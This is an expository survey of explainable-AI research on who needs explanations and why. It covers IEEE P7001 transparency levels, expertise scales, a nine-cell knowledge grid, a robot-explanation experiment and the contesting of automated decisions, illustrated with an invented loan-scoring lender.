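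Standards bodies have another reason to sort people into groups, because a standard has to state requirements that somebody can test. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, which include robots and software such as loan recommendation systems. The draft has five groups: end users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The last three would all be examiners in the six-role model, but the draft separates them because they need different evidence. Certifiers need documents that show how the designers tested a system. Investigators need a recording of what happened before an accident, like the one an aircraft's flight recorder makes. Lawyers need to interpret the investigators' findings and may also ask how the company manages quality. Designers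 and operators have no group because they apply the standard.

For each group, the draft sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5. A robot reaches level 1 for end users if it comes with a manual explaining how it will behave, and level 3 if it can answer "why did you just do that?" The levels for different groups are independent, and a system complies even if it reaches level 1 for only one group. A loan system could therefore comply by keeping records for investigators while offering applicants nothing, which is why Winfield and colleagues say that merely stating that a system complies would be misleading.

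The table shows where five people from the loan example fit in each list. If a list does not mention someone, the entry is based on that list's definitions and is open to argument.

| Person | Tomsett and colleagues | Preece and colleagues | Hong and colleagues | P7001 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who built the model | Creator | Developer | Builder | No group |
| Loan officer | Operator | User | Consumer | End user |
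| Refused applicant | Decision subject | User or ethicist | No group | End user or general public |
| Person whose old loan record trained the model | Data subject | Perhaps ethicist | No group | General public |
| Auditor who checks legal compliance | Examiner | Ethicist | Breaker | Perhaps certifier |

The applicant's place in the P7001 draft affects what they are entitled to know. At level 1, members of the public are entitled to know that they are dealing with a machine, and higher levels add information about the data it collects. Only end users can get an answer to a "why" question. An applicant who never uses the lender's system looks more like a member of the public, but needs the answers to "why" questions that the draft gives to end users.

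IEEE published the final standard in March 2022, and the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* lists the same five groups for it. Winfield and colleagues report that the drafters sometimes found it difficult to foresee what people in a group would want transparency for, and that it was hard to set a requirement without knowing that purpose.

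The draft also relies partly on what people know, since it classes end users and the public as non-experts and the other three groups as experts. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) summarises the draft's highest level for end users as requiring the system to keep adapting its explanations to the individual user's needs and situation. A loan officer in their first week and one with twenty years' experience are both end users, but at that level they could receive different explanations of the same refusal.

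## Sorting people by what they know

A list of roles puts a new loan officer and a veteran in the same group. Sorting people by knowledge could separate them, but many researchers who do this consider only knowledge of machine learning. An officer may learn almost nothing about that in twenty years of lending, so the veteran may rank no higher than the newcomer.

### From novice to expert

Three surveys that first appeared in 2018 group users by how much they know. Two of them cover tools for visualizing the workings of deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. *A user-based taxonomy for deep learning visualization* (Yu and Shi, 2018) divides users into beginners, practitioners, developers and experts. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman et al., 2018) divides them into model developers, model users and non-experts, in order of how much they know about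 deep learning. The third survey, *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni et al., 2018), reviews 226 papers on explainable AI more generally and divides users into AI novices, data experts and AI experts.

In the two surveys of visual tools, the tools for people who know the least are mainly for teaching. One of them, Teachable Machines, lets a visitor train a small image classifier by holding a pencil, a mug and a phone up to a webcam, then watch its scores change as the objects change. Hohman and colleagues count anyone who simply uses an AI-powered product as a non-expert, so a loan applicant with no technical training would probably be one. Learning how an image classifier works would not tell the applicant why the lender refused the loan. Mohseni and colleagues give novices four goals that are closer to what the applicant needs: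 learning how a system works, judging how far to rely on it, checking it for bias, and finding out which of their personal data it uses.

In the middle, Yu and Shi's practitioners want to assess a network's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together. Hohman and colleagues' model users, some of whom are artists, have some technical background but are new to neural networks. They might download a trained model and adapt it. Mohseni and colleagues' data experts, who include data scientists and specialists in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, want to inspect models for failures, compare them and tune them.

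People at the top of the scale mostly get tools for finding and fixing faults. TensorBoard, for example, plots a model's performance while developers train it. Yu and Shi assign debugging to developers and reserve "visual explanation" for experts, so in their scheme explanations go to the people who already know the most.

These pairings come from reviews of existing research, which can show that researchers have mostly built teaching tools for non-experts, but not that non-experts need lessons. The surveys also treat the divisions between groups more cautiously than their scales suggest. Hohman and colleagues note that the groups overlap and that a developer may use a beginner's tool to sharpen their intuition. Mohseni and colleagues write that they separate the groups mainly for "organizational convenience", and they list reducing bias as a goal for both novices and AI experts.

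### What a single line leaves out

In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object that a single scale cannot represent several kinds of knowledge. Suppose an engineer at the invented lender understands exactly how training produced the ten points for each year at an address. A refused tenant has moved three times in five years because landlords kept selling the flats, and knows that moving house is weak evidence of whether someone pays their debts. The tenant knows less than the engineer about the model but more about what one of its inputs measures, and a scale of machine-learning knowledge would rank the tenant as a novice because it leaves out that second kind of knowledge.

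Adding a group for data experts helps only a little, because a doctor and a data scientist then share a category. Even people who work with the same data can read it differently. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) cites fieldwork in which business analysts took a model's accuracy score as an overall grade, while data scientists thought about the types of error behind the same score. A lender's model, for example, can err by approving people who will default or by refusing people who would have repaid.

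The idea of stages from novice to expert has critics outside computer science too. Suresh and colleagues draw on Dall'Alba and Sandberg, who argued that stage models assume we know what skilled performance consists of, and that they draw attention away from the skill itself and towards the stages. Such models also focus on what people think and neglect what they learn by doing. Researchers in participatory design, who involve the people affected by a technology in designing it, hold that everyone in the process has valuable expertise from lived experience, including some they would struggle to put into words.

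Skill also carries over from other tools. Cai and colleagues, cited by Suresh and colleagues, found that medical practitioners wanted an "AI primer", as one would expect of people at the novice end of a scale. But because they had worked with other clinical technology, the same practitioners already understood that a model's output would not be perfect, and they could list test cases for an AI assistant. They did not need an explanation that began by warning them that models make mistakes.

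The usefulness of an explanation may therefore depend on the particular thing a person does not know. Mohseni and colleagues report an experiment by Coppers and colleagues in which extra explanation did not necessarily improve a translation system for expert translators. The translators preferred the system with explanations when these contained information that was not readily available to them. Placing the translators on a scale of expertise would not show which facts they lacked.

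Ranking people on a single scale is still useful for a narrow purpose. If a lender wants to know whether its staff can read a chart of Shapley values, a short test of that skill would be cheap and probably good enough. But it would be a mistake to treat the result as a measure of everything the staff know.

### Nine kinds of knowledge

Suresh and colleagues replace the line with a grid. Its columns are three types of knowledge, which they adapted from work on expertise by Fleck and by Eraut. *Formal* knowledge is theory that people learn from textbooks and long study. *Instrumental* knowledge is the ability to apply theory with tools, which people learn through demonstration and practice. *Personal* knowledge comes from taking part in something. It includes memories, self-knowledge and cultural values, and it is hard to write down.

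The rows are the contexts in which people have this knowledge. *Machine learning* covers what someone needs to know to build or run models. The *data domain* is the subject of the data, such as medicine or lending, and how people collect and analyse data about it. The *milieu* is the setting in which a person encounters the system, including both the physical place, such as a bank or courthouse, and the surrounding society. Social practices such as *redlining*, in which lenders refuse credit to whole neighbourhoods, often because of residents' ethnicity, are part of the milieu.

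The table lists the nine cells. The second column follows Suresh and colleagues' examples, and the third adds people around the invented lender. The last column gives the number of papers, out of 58, in which they found people with that kind of knowledge.

| Cell | What it covers | Person around the lender | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, formal | The mathematics of models and training | Engineer who can derive how training sets the weights | 15 |
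| Machine learning, instrumental | Toolkits and ready-made models | Analyst who fits scoring models with standard software | 23 |
| Machine learning, personal | Tricks of the trade, such as which settings tend to work | Engineer with a feel for what to try first | 2 |
| Data domain, formal | Theories of the subject, such as case law or symptoms and treatments | Economist who studies why borrowers default | 19 |
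| Data domain, instrumental | Experience with related technology, such as medical devices | Loan officer who used an older scoring system | 17 |
| Data domain, personal | Memories of similar events | Applicant who once fell behind on a loan | 12 |
| Milieu, formal | Theories about society, such as accounts of redlining | Scholar of housing discrimination | 4 |
| Milieu, instrumental | Familiarity with everyday systems, such as virtual assistants | Applicant who uses a voice assistant daily | 10 |
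| Milieu, personal | Lived experience, values and attitudes | Tenant in a district that lenders have long avoided | 13 |

The same person can have knowledge in several cells of the grid, and people don't have to be ranked. The grid also separates people whom a scale would lump together as non-experts. Suresh and colleagues imagine someone who distrusts a model from the start because they have followed news reports about recommendation algorithms radicalising people. They suggest first showing this person a summary of the model's strengths and weaknesses. Someone who has dabbled in coding might prefer to change the inputs and see what happens. Both suggestions are plausible, but Suresh and colleagues did not test them.

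Suresh and colleagues also use the contexts to describe what an explanation can leave out. An account of a loan refusal in terms of the model might mention the ten points a year. An account in terms of the data domain might add that the training data contain few borrowers from the applicant's district. They would call both accounts incomplete unless they also covered the milieu, for instance by explaining that redlining is why there were so few borrowers. No feature-importance method could produce the explanation about redlining from the model alone, so somebody who knows the district's history would have to write it.

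A more immediate use is recruiting people for experiments. If a researcher testing a diagnosis tool cannot find enough doctors, medical students may be an acceptable substitute because they share the doctors' formal knowledge of medicine. A study of explanations of loan decisions would need people whose experience of banks and credit resembles the applicants', and a general pool of online volunteers might not include many of them.

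The counts come from a sample of 58 papers on interpretability published up to about 2020. At least two of the researchers read each paper and resolved any disagreement about its placement through discussion. A paper can appear in several cells, so the counts add up to 115. Nearly two-thirds of these entries, 74, are for formal or instrumental knowledge of machine learning or the data domain. Only four are for formal knowledge of the milieu, and these include ethicists and students of information policy.

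The small numbers reflect how little attention researchers had paid to these kinds of knowledge, not how few people have them. Tricks of the trade appear in two papers, though most experienced engineers presumably know some. Suresh and colleagues also report that their vocabulary could describe the people in all these papers, but the sample included work they had used to build the grid, such as Tomsett and colleagues' six roles, so this is weaker support than it sounds.

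### One title, several cells

Auditors appear twice in Suresh and colleagues' table of coded papers. Internal financial auditors have instrumental knowledge of the data domain, while the auditors in Tomsett and colleagues' role-based model have instrumental knowledge of the milieu. Suresh and colleagues also give auditors as an example of people who may have instrumental knowledge of both machine learning and the data domain. The title "auditor" therefore appears in all three contexts, which is reasonable, since one auditor may have spent a career on bank accounts and another on discrimination complaints, and an explanation that suits the first could be useless to the second.

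Product managers are harder to place. The paper's text puts them in the data domain, alongside artists and subject experts, but its table puts them in the milieu. Both passages refer to the same people, the product managers in Hong and colleagues' interview study. A product manager at the lender would know what customers complain about and how branches use the system. Under the definitions, this could count as knowledge of lending or as knowledge of the setting in which customers meet the system. Two design teams could therefore put the same manager in different cells and write different explanations for that person.

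The medical practitioners in Cai and colleagues' study appear in four cells of the grid, because they had medical training, clinical experience, some familiarity with computer-aided diagnosis, and knowledge of their own type of hospital. A single label could not record all four. Decision subjects in general, however, appear under personal knowledge of the data domain, while loan applicants, who are also decision subjects, appear under personal knowledge of the milieu. Suresh and colleagues explain that finance is part of everyday life, so applicants learn about it by dealing with banks, whereas patients learn about a particular illness by having it. But an applicant who has spent years repairing a bad credit record has learned about a particular subject through experience, much as a patient does.

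A job title is thus a poor substitute for asking what someone knows, and the grid works better as a list of questions than as a set of categories. Even then, it doesn't record how much someone knows, so the new loan officer with a week's experience and the veteran with twenty years both count as having instrumental knowledge of lending.

Suresh and colleagues have doubts about two of their categories, personal knowledge and milieu. When they read the papers, they often found personal knowledge the hardest type to define, and experimenters may find it hard to observe. Fleck and Eraut had distinguished further types, including tacit knowledge, cultural knowledge and knowledge that depends on a particular situation, but the papers offered too little evidence to separate them, so Suresh and colleagues grouped all of these under "personal". "Milieu" is also broad, covering physical, social and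 cultural surroundings. It includes both a noisy branch office and a history of housing discrimination, which call for very different changes to an explanation. Suresh and colleagues accept that these two categories may come to blur separate concerns, as the older ones did.

They also acknowledge that expertise depends partly on persuading others that one has it. The refused tenant may know why years at an address is a bad measure of reliability, but that knowledge will not change the model unless someone at the lender takes it seriously.

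### The same explanations, read by two groups

The scales and the grid are both based on the assumption that what people know affects how they read an explanation. Ehsan and colleagues tested this by showing the same explanations to people with and without a background in AI. The first group was 96 undergraduates taking an AI course at a large American university. The second was 83 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They had to report that they knew nothing about programming or AI and had taken no AI classes. Everyone in both groups took a knowledge test and rated their own knowledge. All participants were adults aged 25 or under, and the two groups had similar levels of education.

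Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and relied on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched six videos in which three robots succeeded and failed at this. The robots made exactly the same moves, which came from the same algorithm, and differed only in what they displayed or said along the way:

- One gave reasons for its moves in everyday language. A separate language system produced these by imitating how a person might explain the same moves.
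- One announced each move without a reason, as in "I will move right."
- One displayed only numbers. These were *Q-values*, the algorithm's estimates of how much future reward each possible move would bring, but nothing told participants this or showed which number belonged to which move.

Participants then ranked the robots on five qualities and explained their rankings in writing. In the table, ">" means that a group ranked one robot significantly higher than another, and "=" means that the difference was not statistically significant.

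| Quality | AI students | People without an AI background |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the robot | Reasons > announcements = numbers | Reasons = announcements > numbers |
| Understandability | Reasons > announcements > numbers | Reasons = announcements > numbers |
| Intelligence | Reasons > numbers > announcements | No significant differences |
| Friendliness | Reasons > announcements > numbers | Reasons > announcements > numbers |
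| Willingness to give a second chance | Reasons > announcements = numbers | Reasons = announcements > numbers |

Across both groups, the robot that gave reasons had 5.5 times the odds of a higher ranking compared with the robot that announced its moves, which had 2.66 times the odds compared with the robot with numbers. The groups did not differ significantly in how they ranked the robot that gave reasons, but they did differ on the other two. Across the five qualities, people without an AI background had about twice the students' odds of ranking the announcing robot higher, and the students had about 2.15 times the other group's odds of ranking the robot with numbers higher.

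The written answers suggest that people with technical training can prefer numbers without being able to use them, although a scale of knowledge would attribute the preference to that ability. A few students worked out that each number stood for a move and that the robot chose the highest, but most could not say what the numbers meant. The students still ranked this robot as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves, although they found it harder to understand. Many wrote that the numbers showed an algorithm at work and that they could use them to find faults if the robot failed. The numbers were Q-values, which would have been of limited help in finding faults because they show which move the algorithm prefers but not how it came to prefer it.

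Some people in the other group trusted the numbers for nearly the opposite reason. One wrote: "Because I could not understand [the robot's] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." Others associated numbers with precision. This group also found the plain announcements useful, although Ehsan and colleagues had included them as a comparison with no explanatory value. When the robot announced that it would move right and then did, people took this as a sign that it was working properly.

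Knowing about AI changed what people wanted to do with an explanation, but it did not stop them from reading too much into it. Their rankings are also a poor guide to which explanation was most informative, because they preferred reasons that imitated a person's account of the moves to numbers from the calculation that chose those moves.

The experiment cannot show that AI training caused the differences, because Ehsan and colleagues could not assign people to a background at random. One group came from a single university course and the other from a paid-work website, so they may also have differed in how much they used AI or other technology. The undergraduates were not experienced engineers, and an engineer debugging a real robot would normally have labels on the numbers. In the grid's terms, the participants differed in formal and practical knowledge of machine learning, but none had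 experience of the domain. A comparison between experienced and inexperienced loan officers might give quite different results.

### Liking an explanation and understanding it

More recent studies have compared people with different levels of AI knowledge, though with other tasks and explanations. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) tested explanations, including estimates of Shapley values, in a system for people who do not program. Novices rated the explanations more positively than experts did, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.082). Experts were more critical of missing detail. These results fit the idea that novices want simplicity and experts want depth, although a high rating does not show that a novice understood the explanation.

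*Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) measured both opinion and understanding among human-resources managers who were shown a system that recommends job candidates. Managers who rated their own AI literacy as high were more likely to feel that explanations helped them, but their measured understanding was lower. The study suggests they may have been overconfident. Counterfactual explanations either made no difference to understanding or reduced it, particularly among managers with low or medium literacy. Explanations that turned the system's rules into human-like justifications failed at every level of literacy. Human-like reasons were the most popular kind in the robot experiment, but Ehsan and colleagues did not test whether people who liked them could predict the robot's next action.

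If self-rated literacy is a poor guide, a lender could instead ask how well people understand each input feature. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents two questionnaires for this purpose, developed with 1,440 participants in the main data collection. They cover what a feature means, how it is measured, and why it might help to predict the outcome. One example in the paper is a loan refusal explained by the applicant's "income" and "character". Most people know what income is, but "character" could mean many things. A lender could give the questionnaires to a sample of applicants before building its model, then favour the features they understand.

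With this method, people say whether they know a specific term, such as "debt ratio", rather than how expert they are. They are still rating their own understanding, so the overconfidence that may have affected the human-resources managers could affect these scores too. The method also averages the answers across a group. If most applicants understand "debt ratio", the term will score well, and the lender will keep using it in letters to applicants who don't know it.

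## What it means to need an explanation

An applicant who was refused a loan may know what a debt ratio is and still have no use for being told their own. Knowing the term only means that they could understand an explanation containing it. Researchers use the word "need" loosely, to mean what a person requires for some purpose, what they would like, what they have a right to, or what somebody else supposes they require.

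### Needing, wanting and being entitled

A person needs an explanation for a purpose if achieving that purpose without it would be impossible or much harder. *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) similarly treats explanation methods as means to an end, which is some kind of knowledge for a particular stakeholder. An applicant whose debt ratio the lender has recorded wrongly needs to see the recorded figure, even if they never think to ask for it. Another applicant, who has since borrowed from a different bank, may want the reasons for the refusal out of curiosity, without needing them for anything.

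Asking people what they want is therefore an unreliable way to find out what they need. Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Explanation Needs*, describe two problems with asking. When designers offer a particular explanation, people tend to accept it because they see no harm in it, a habit that earlier researchers named the "why-not mentality". When designers ask an open question instead, people have to imagine which explanations they might have wanted, and they may get this wrong. Unneeded explanations can cause stress and add to the mental effort of using a system.

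In an earlier study, Deters and colleagues avoided both problems by making explanations available at every point in a program and recording which ones people opened. This works, but someone has to write all the explanations in advance. For the 2025 study, 66 people recalled moments when software had confused them and described what they did next. From these accounts, the researchers identified 17 kinds of behaviour that might reveal a need for explanation. For example, someone probably needs an explanation after getting a password wrong several times, but not after mistyping it once. The method suits programs that people use repeatedly, but it is harder to apply to a loan applicant who reads one letter, because there is little behaviour to observe.

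Being entitled to an explanation is different from needing one. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right to have a human intervene in certain automated decisions, to state their view and to contest the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) reports that some legal scholars derive a right to an explanation from the right to contest. Critics reply that such a right would hold algorithms to a stricter standard than traditional institutions meet.

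*Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) notes that even policy texts that call for explanations do not specify whether these should be local or global, or whether people should get them before or after a decision. A lender might satisfy such a text with a general description of its model, which would be useless to the applicant with the wrong debt ratio on file.

### Needs that nobody asked about

Many of the needs in the research literature are attributed, meaning that a researcher has said what a group needs without asking its members. Lipton (2017) complained about this habit in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* The title is a line Lipton kept hearing in various forms at conferences, about a doctor who refuses a neural network's diagnosis unless it comes with reasons. Few of the people repeating it had asked doctors what they wanted. Lipton thought the field should first establish what stakeholders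 would refuse to accept, what they want instead, and whether those wants are reasonable and feasible.

A later review supports Lipton's complaint, which rested on personal experience. Langer and colleagues collected 29 things that stakeholders supposedly want from explainable systems, such as fairness, safety and usability, from more than 100 publications. Most of the publications only claimed that explanations would help. Of the 29 sources listed for the idea that explanations make people more willing to accept a system, 27 had not investigated it. When a publication did not say who wanted something, Langer and colleagues assigned the wish to a group themselves, and they acknowledge that they relied mostly on common sense.

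Papers in other fields then reuse such lists. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a paper about the construction industry, adapts Langer and colleagues' list and states that a construction manager with a new safety system "would most likely want an overview". This is a reasonable guess, but it could have been tested by talking to a few construction managers.

Newer counts suggest that researchers still seldom involve the people they write about, although the counts differ widely. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a database. They filtered these for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. Of the 253 papers left, 128 had tested something with people. That is 0.7 percent of the total, which is probably too low because the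 filter omitted the common phrase "user study".

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to answer questions about 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and found user studies in 11 percent of them. They checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88 percent. The 11 percent figure doesn't measure how often researchers asked people what they needed, since researchers can test an explanation on people without asking what they would use it for. Suh and colleagues report that in many of the tests they read, researchers simply asked participants whether they found something explainable.

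### Two goals, seven objectives and five tasks

Suresh and colleagues use their grid to describe what people know, and describe what people need separately, on three levels. The top level has two long-term *goals*, understanding the model (found in 16 of their 58 papers) and trusting it (found in 26). They do not expect anyone to achieve these goals directly. Understanding builds up through repeated use, and trust may come partly from regulation.

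Seven *objectives*, which are things a person is trying to get done, come below the goals. The examples in the table are about the invented lender.

| Objective | Example | Papers (of 58) |
|---|---|---|
| Debug or improve the model | An engineer finds out why it refuses people who would have repaid | 21 |
| Comply with standards or regulations | An auditor checks that the lender may lawfully use each input | 17 |
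| Act on the output | A loan officer decides how much weight to give a score of 430 | 13 |
| Justify or explain an action | The officer gives the applicant a reason for the refusal | 21 |
| Know how one's data are used | A former borrower asks whether the lender trained a model on their record | 6 |
| Learn about a domain | An economist looks for signs of who defaults | 10 |
| Contest a decision | The applicant asks the lender to reverse the refusal | 7 |

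The lowest level consists of five *tasks*, the things a person does with the information in front of them. Techniques such as counterfactual explanations are ways of carrying out a task, not needs at any level of this scheme.

| Task | Objectives it can serve | Papers (of 58) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether one prediction is reliable | Act on the output; contest | 5 |
| Detect mistaken, discriminatory or arbitrary behaviour | Debug; comply; contest | 8 |
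| See what information the model uses | Justify; know how one's data are used | 6 |
| See how different factors influence the output | Learn about a domain; comply | 11 |
| Know the model's strengths and limits | Act on the output; debug | 5 |

The second table is based on the links that Suresh and colleagues discuss, but other links are possible. Suresh and colleagues separate tasks from objectives because one task can serve several objectives and one objective can require several tasks.

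Suppose that members of an ethnic minority move house more often than other people in the lender's area, so they score lower under the rule that gives ten points for each year at an address. Three people might want to detect this. An engineer debugging the model needs to trace the lower scores to the address rule. A compliance officer needs to check whether the difference in refusals between groups is within what the law allows, and may not care which input causes it unless it is too large. A refused applicant from the minority needs evidence that the rule changed their own result.

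All three are detecting discrimination, but they need different information. The applicant's letter describes one case, so it cannot reveal a pattern. Evidence of a pattern strong enough to make the lender change its model might still leave the applicant who scored 430 without a loan. With the average six years at an address instead of four, this applicant would have scored 450, which is still a refusal.

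### What the counts leave out

Debugging and justification each appear in 21 papers, compared with seven for contestation and fewer than seven for data use. The difference may be larger than these counts show. Suresh and colleagues report that the papers on contestation and data use mostly argued from law that people have these needs, and did not develop methods to meet them. One of the seven contestation entries comes from a paper on manipulative design and quotes the phrase "present an incontestable subset of reasons to the bank employee", which sounds more like a way to prevent a challenge than to support one.

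The count for justification is also hard to interpret, because Suresh and colleagues include under it both a doctor who wants to defend a decision to a patient and a person who wants to know why a decision was made about them. The doctor wants to be believed, but the other person may want to find a flaw, so a paper that helps one may do little for the other.

The sample ends in about 2020, and newer counts use different categories. *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023) found that 20 papers aimed at improvement, six at accountability, three at understanding, and two each at transparency and fairness. Developers are the main users in that field, so the emphasis on improvement is unsurprising.

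Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people who had worked with explanation methods, about 70 percent of them academics. When asked what their explanations were for, 59 percent chose understanding patterns in data, 59 percent trust, 53 percent debugging, and 9 percent complying with regulations. The published answers do not include contesting a decision or learning how one's data are used, perhaps because nobody had these aims or because the questionnaire did not offer them. Only 29 percent had intended their explanations for non-experts.

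None of this replicates the 2021 count, but it agrees with what specialists say. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) still describes contestation as neglected compared with *recourse*, which means helping people change their circumstances to get a better decision next time. It suggests that companies have little incentive to give people evidence against the companies' own decisions.

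### Is persuasion a need?

Some of the 58 papers discussed explanations that persuade people, for instance to follow a recommendation. Suresh and colleagues left persuasion off their list because the company that deploys a system imposes this need on others, whereas the listed needs come from the stakeholders themselves. They are less definite near the end of the paper, where they mention persuasion and adoption as needs that do not quite fit and say it will take more evidence to decide where they belong.

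Excluding persuasion makes practical sense because designers use lists of needs to judge whether an explanation works. If persuasion were on the list, a letter that stopped refused applicants from complaining would count as a success, even if half of them had good grounds to complain.

But the stated reason is hard to apply consistently. A company that deploys a system is itself a stakeholder on most definitions, and its wish to persuade customers is its own. Some needs on the list also come from outside, since an engineer may care about compliance only because the law and the employer require it. The list also includes persuasion under the name of trust. Suresh and colleagues counted under that goal a passage about "trust for tool adoption and continued use", which is what a company selling the tool would hope for.

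Langer and colleagues handle this more openly by listing acceptance as something that deployers want. They also list *calibrated* trust, meaning that people should trust a system as much as it deserves. The two aims conflict when a system is bad. An explanation that leads a loan officer to stop relying on a faulty model improves calibration but reduces acceptance. Deters and colleagues say explanations can have the negative effect of lowering trust by revealing flaws, but this could be the most useful thing an explanation does for the officer, or for an applicant whom the model would have wrongly refused.

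It seems best to record persuasion as the company's aim and never as the applicant's need. An auditor reading the lender's refusal letters would want to know that the lender wrote them partly to discourage complaints.

### From explanation to understanding

Langer and colleagues propose a sequence for how an explanation is supposed to help people achieve the listed objectives. An explanation method produces information, a person engages with it and comes to understand the system better, and this understanding helps to satisfy what the researchers call a *desideratum*. The context can strengthen or weaken each of the last two steps. For example, a loan officer with a queue of customers may not have time to take in an explanation that would be clear on a quieter day.

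The sequence helps to locate failures. If a refused applicant is still stuck after reading the lender's letter, the letter may have contained the wrong information, the applicant may not have understood it, or they may have understood it but been unable to act on it. Each problem needs a different fix, and plainer wording would solve only the second.

Langer and colleagues hold that understanding is crucial for satisfying desiderata in general, a term they use for interests, goals, expectations, needs and demands. That is convincing when an engineer wants to find a bug, but less so when a company wants its robot to be accepted. In Ehsan and colleagues' robot experiment, one participant judged a robot to be intelligent because its numbers made no sense to them. That answer could have satisfied such a company, although the participant had understood nothing. Using one word for both the engineer's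 and the company's aims obscures this difference.

They distinguish two ways of satisfying a desideratum. It is *substantially* satisfied if the system has the property that someone wants, and *epistemically* satisfied if that person can tell whether it does. An explanation can help an applicant find out whether a model is fair, but it does not make the model fairer unless somebody acts on what it reveals.

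### When something else would help more

Some stakeholders make demands that no explanation can meet. Lipton imagines stakeholders who insist that whoever decides on a loan must understand what a loan is and what it means to repay one. If an explanation had to demonstrate that understanding, no technique could produce one for a model that had only learned to match past records, and these stakeholders would need a different decision-maker.

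Someone who wants to know whether a model is reliable usually needs test results. Huang and Grote point out that reliability depends on a model's record over many cases, which an explanation of one case cannot supply. Experts have to do the testing, and other people need assurance that competent experts did it properly. But test results can mislead when conditions change, for example when a recession begins after a lender has tested its model. Explanations may then help experts notice that a model relies on something it should not. Huang and Grote cite researchers, however, who think better data preparation and checks for unfamiliar inputs would be more efficient.

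A person who believes a decision about them is wrong often needs a correction or an appeal. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that standard explanations give such a person only weak grounds for a reversal. Suppose the invented lender refuses someone who scores 479 and approves someone almost identical who scores 480. If two such similar people should get the same answer, the lender has made a mistake, but it may have been the approval, so the comparison does not prove that the refusal was wrong.

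They identify three kinds of evidence that would do more, each judged by the lender's own standards:

- *Incorrect data.* If the applicant's debt ratio is really 10 percent and not 35, the score rises from 430 to 480 and the lender should approve the loan. The applicant needs to see the record and have somebody correct it.
- *Disagreement among equally good models.* Suppose the lender could have trained 100 models that fit its data and its knowledge of lending equally well, and 40 of them would approve this applicant while 60 would refuse. Whichever answer the data really support, at least 40 of the models are wrong. If the lender has no reason to prefer the model it happened to choose, the chance that its decision is mistaken is at least 40 percent.
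- *Overlooked evidence.* A student accused of cheating can show a professor earlier drafts of an essay. A model with three inputs cannot take account of a fourth, so an applicant with similarly strong evidence needs a person who can consider it and overrule the model.

For the first kind, Freiesleben and colleagues propose letting people test a limited number of alternative inputs on the model, and Huang and Grote suggest something similar. The applicant could enter a debt ratio of 10 percent and see the decision change, even if the lender's chosen explanation did not mention debt. The applicant would still have to find the mistake, and proving the true figure might require documents they do not have.

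In their argument against explanations, Freiesleben and colleagues consider only challenges to what the lender believes about a person and leave aside challenges to the lender's principles. A tenant who thinks the address rule is unfair is objecting to a principle, not to a wrongly entered number or the choice of model, and still needs a global explanation to learn that the rule exists.

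## People who receive decisions and recommendations

A tenant who objects to the address rule may also want to borrow again next year, and may suspect the lender has the wrong debt ratio on file. The lender usually sends one letter, which has to meet all three needs or neglect some.

### Four uses for an explanation of a refusal

The table lists four things that the invented applicant, who scored 430 against a threshold of 480, might want to do.

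| Purpose | Information that serves it | In the invented case | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the refusal | The score, the threshold, and each feature's contribution against a stated comparison group | 50 points short; 40 points below the average applicant on income | What to do about it |
| Get a different result next time | Counterfactuals, with the conditions under which they hold | 12,500 more income, at the same address and with the same debt ratio | Whether the rule is fair |
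| Correct wrong data | The recorded inputs and where each came from | 40,000; 35 percent; four years | How the formula uses them |
| Contest the decision | The rule, the evidence for it, and a person who can reverse the decision | Ten points a year, and how often people with short stays repaid | How to qualify if the challenge fails |

A lender that tells an applicant how to qualify next time is treating the present refusal as final. An applicant who spends two years raising their income by 12,500 has left the address rule unchallenged and may have missed the deadline for a complaint. A lender can therefore steer people away from contesting a decision by filling the letter with accurate, helpful advice.

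Information given for one purpose can happen to serve another. If a lender tells a rejected applicant that a debt ratio of 10 percent instead of 35 would have been enough, the applicant learns that the lender recorded 35 percent and can spot a mistake in that figure. If the lender had only said what income would have been enough, the applicant would probably have missed the mistake.

### Which explanations people prefer

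*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 698 people in the United States. Each participant read one of six scenarios, such as a loan refusal, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation, and ranked six explanations of the result. One explanation listed all the causes, and another was a counterfactual. A third compared the person with someone who got the opposite result, and a fourth compared them with their own past. The last two, one short and one long, compared them with someone who got the same result.

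On average across all scenarios, participants ranked the complete list of causes highest on every quality, including how understandable and useful it was. They ranked counterfactuals second from last for being understandable and for giving enough information. But in the loan scenario, the counterfactual and the comparison with a successful applicant were the most popular, and the complete list did less well than elsewhere. A lender that relied on the overall averages would therefore have chosen a less popular explanation. Perhaps people who have just received a yes-or-no answer mainly want to know what separates a yes from a no.

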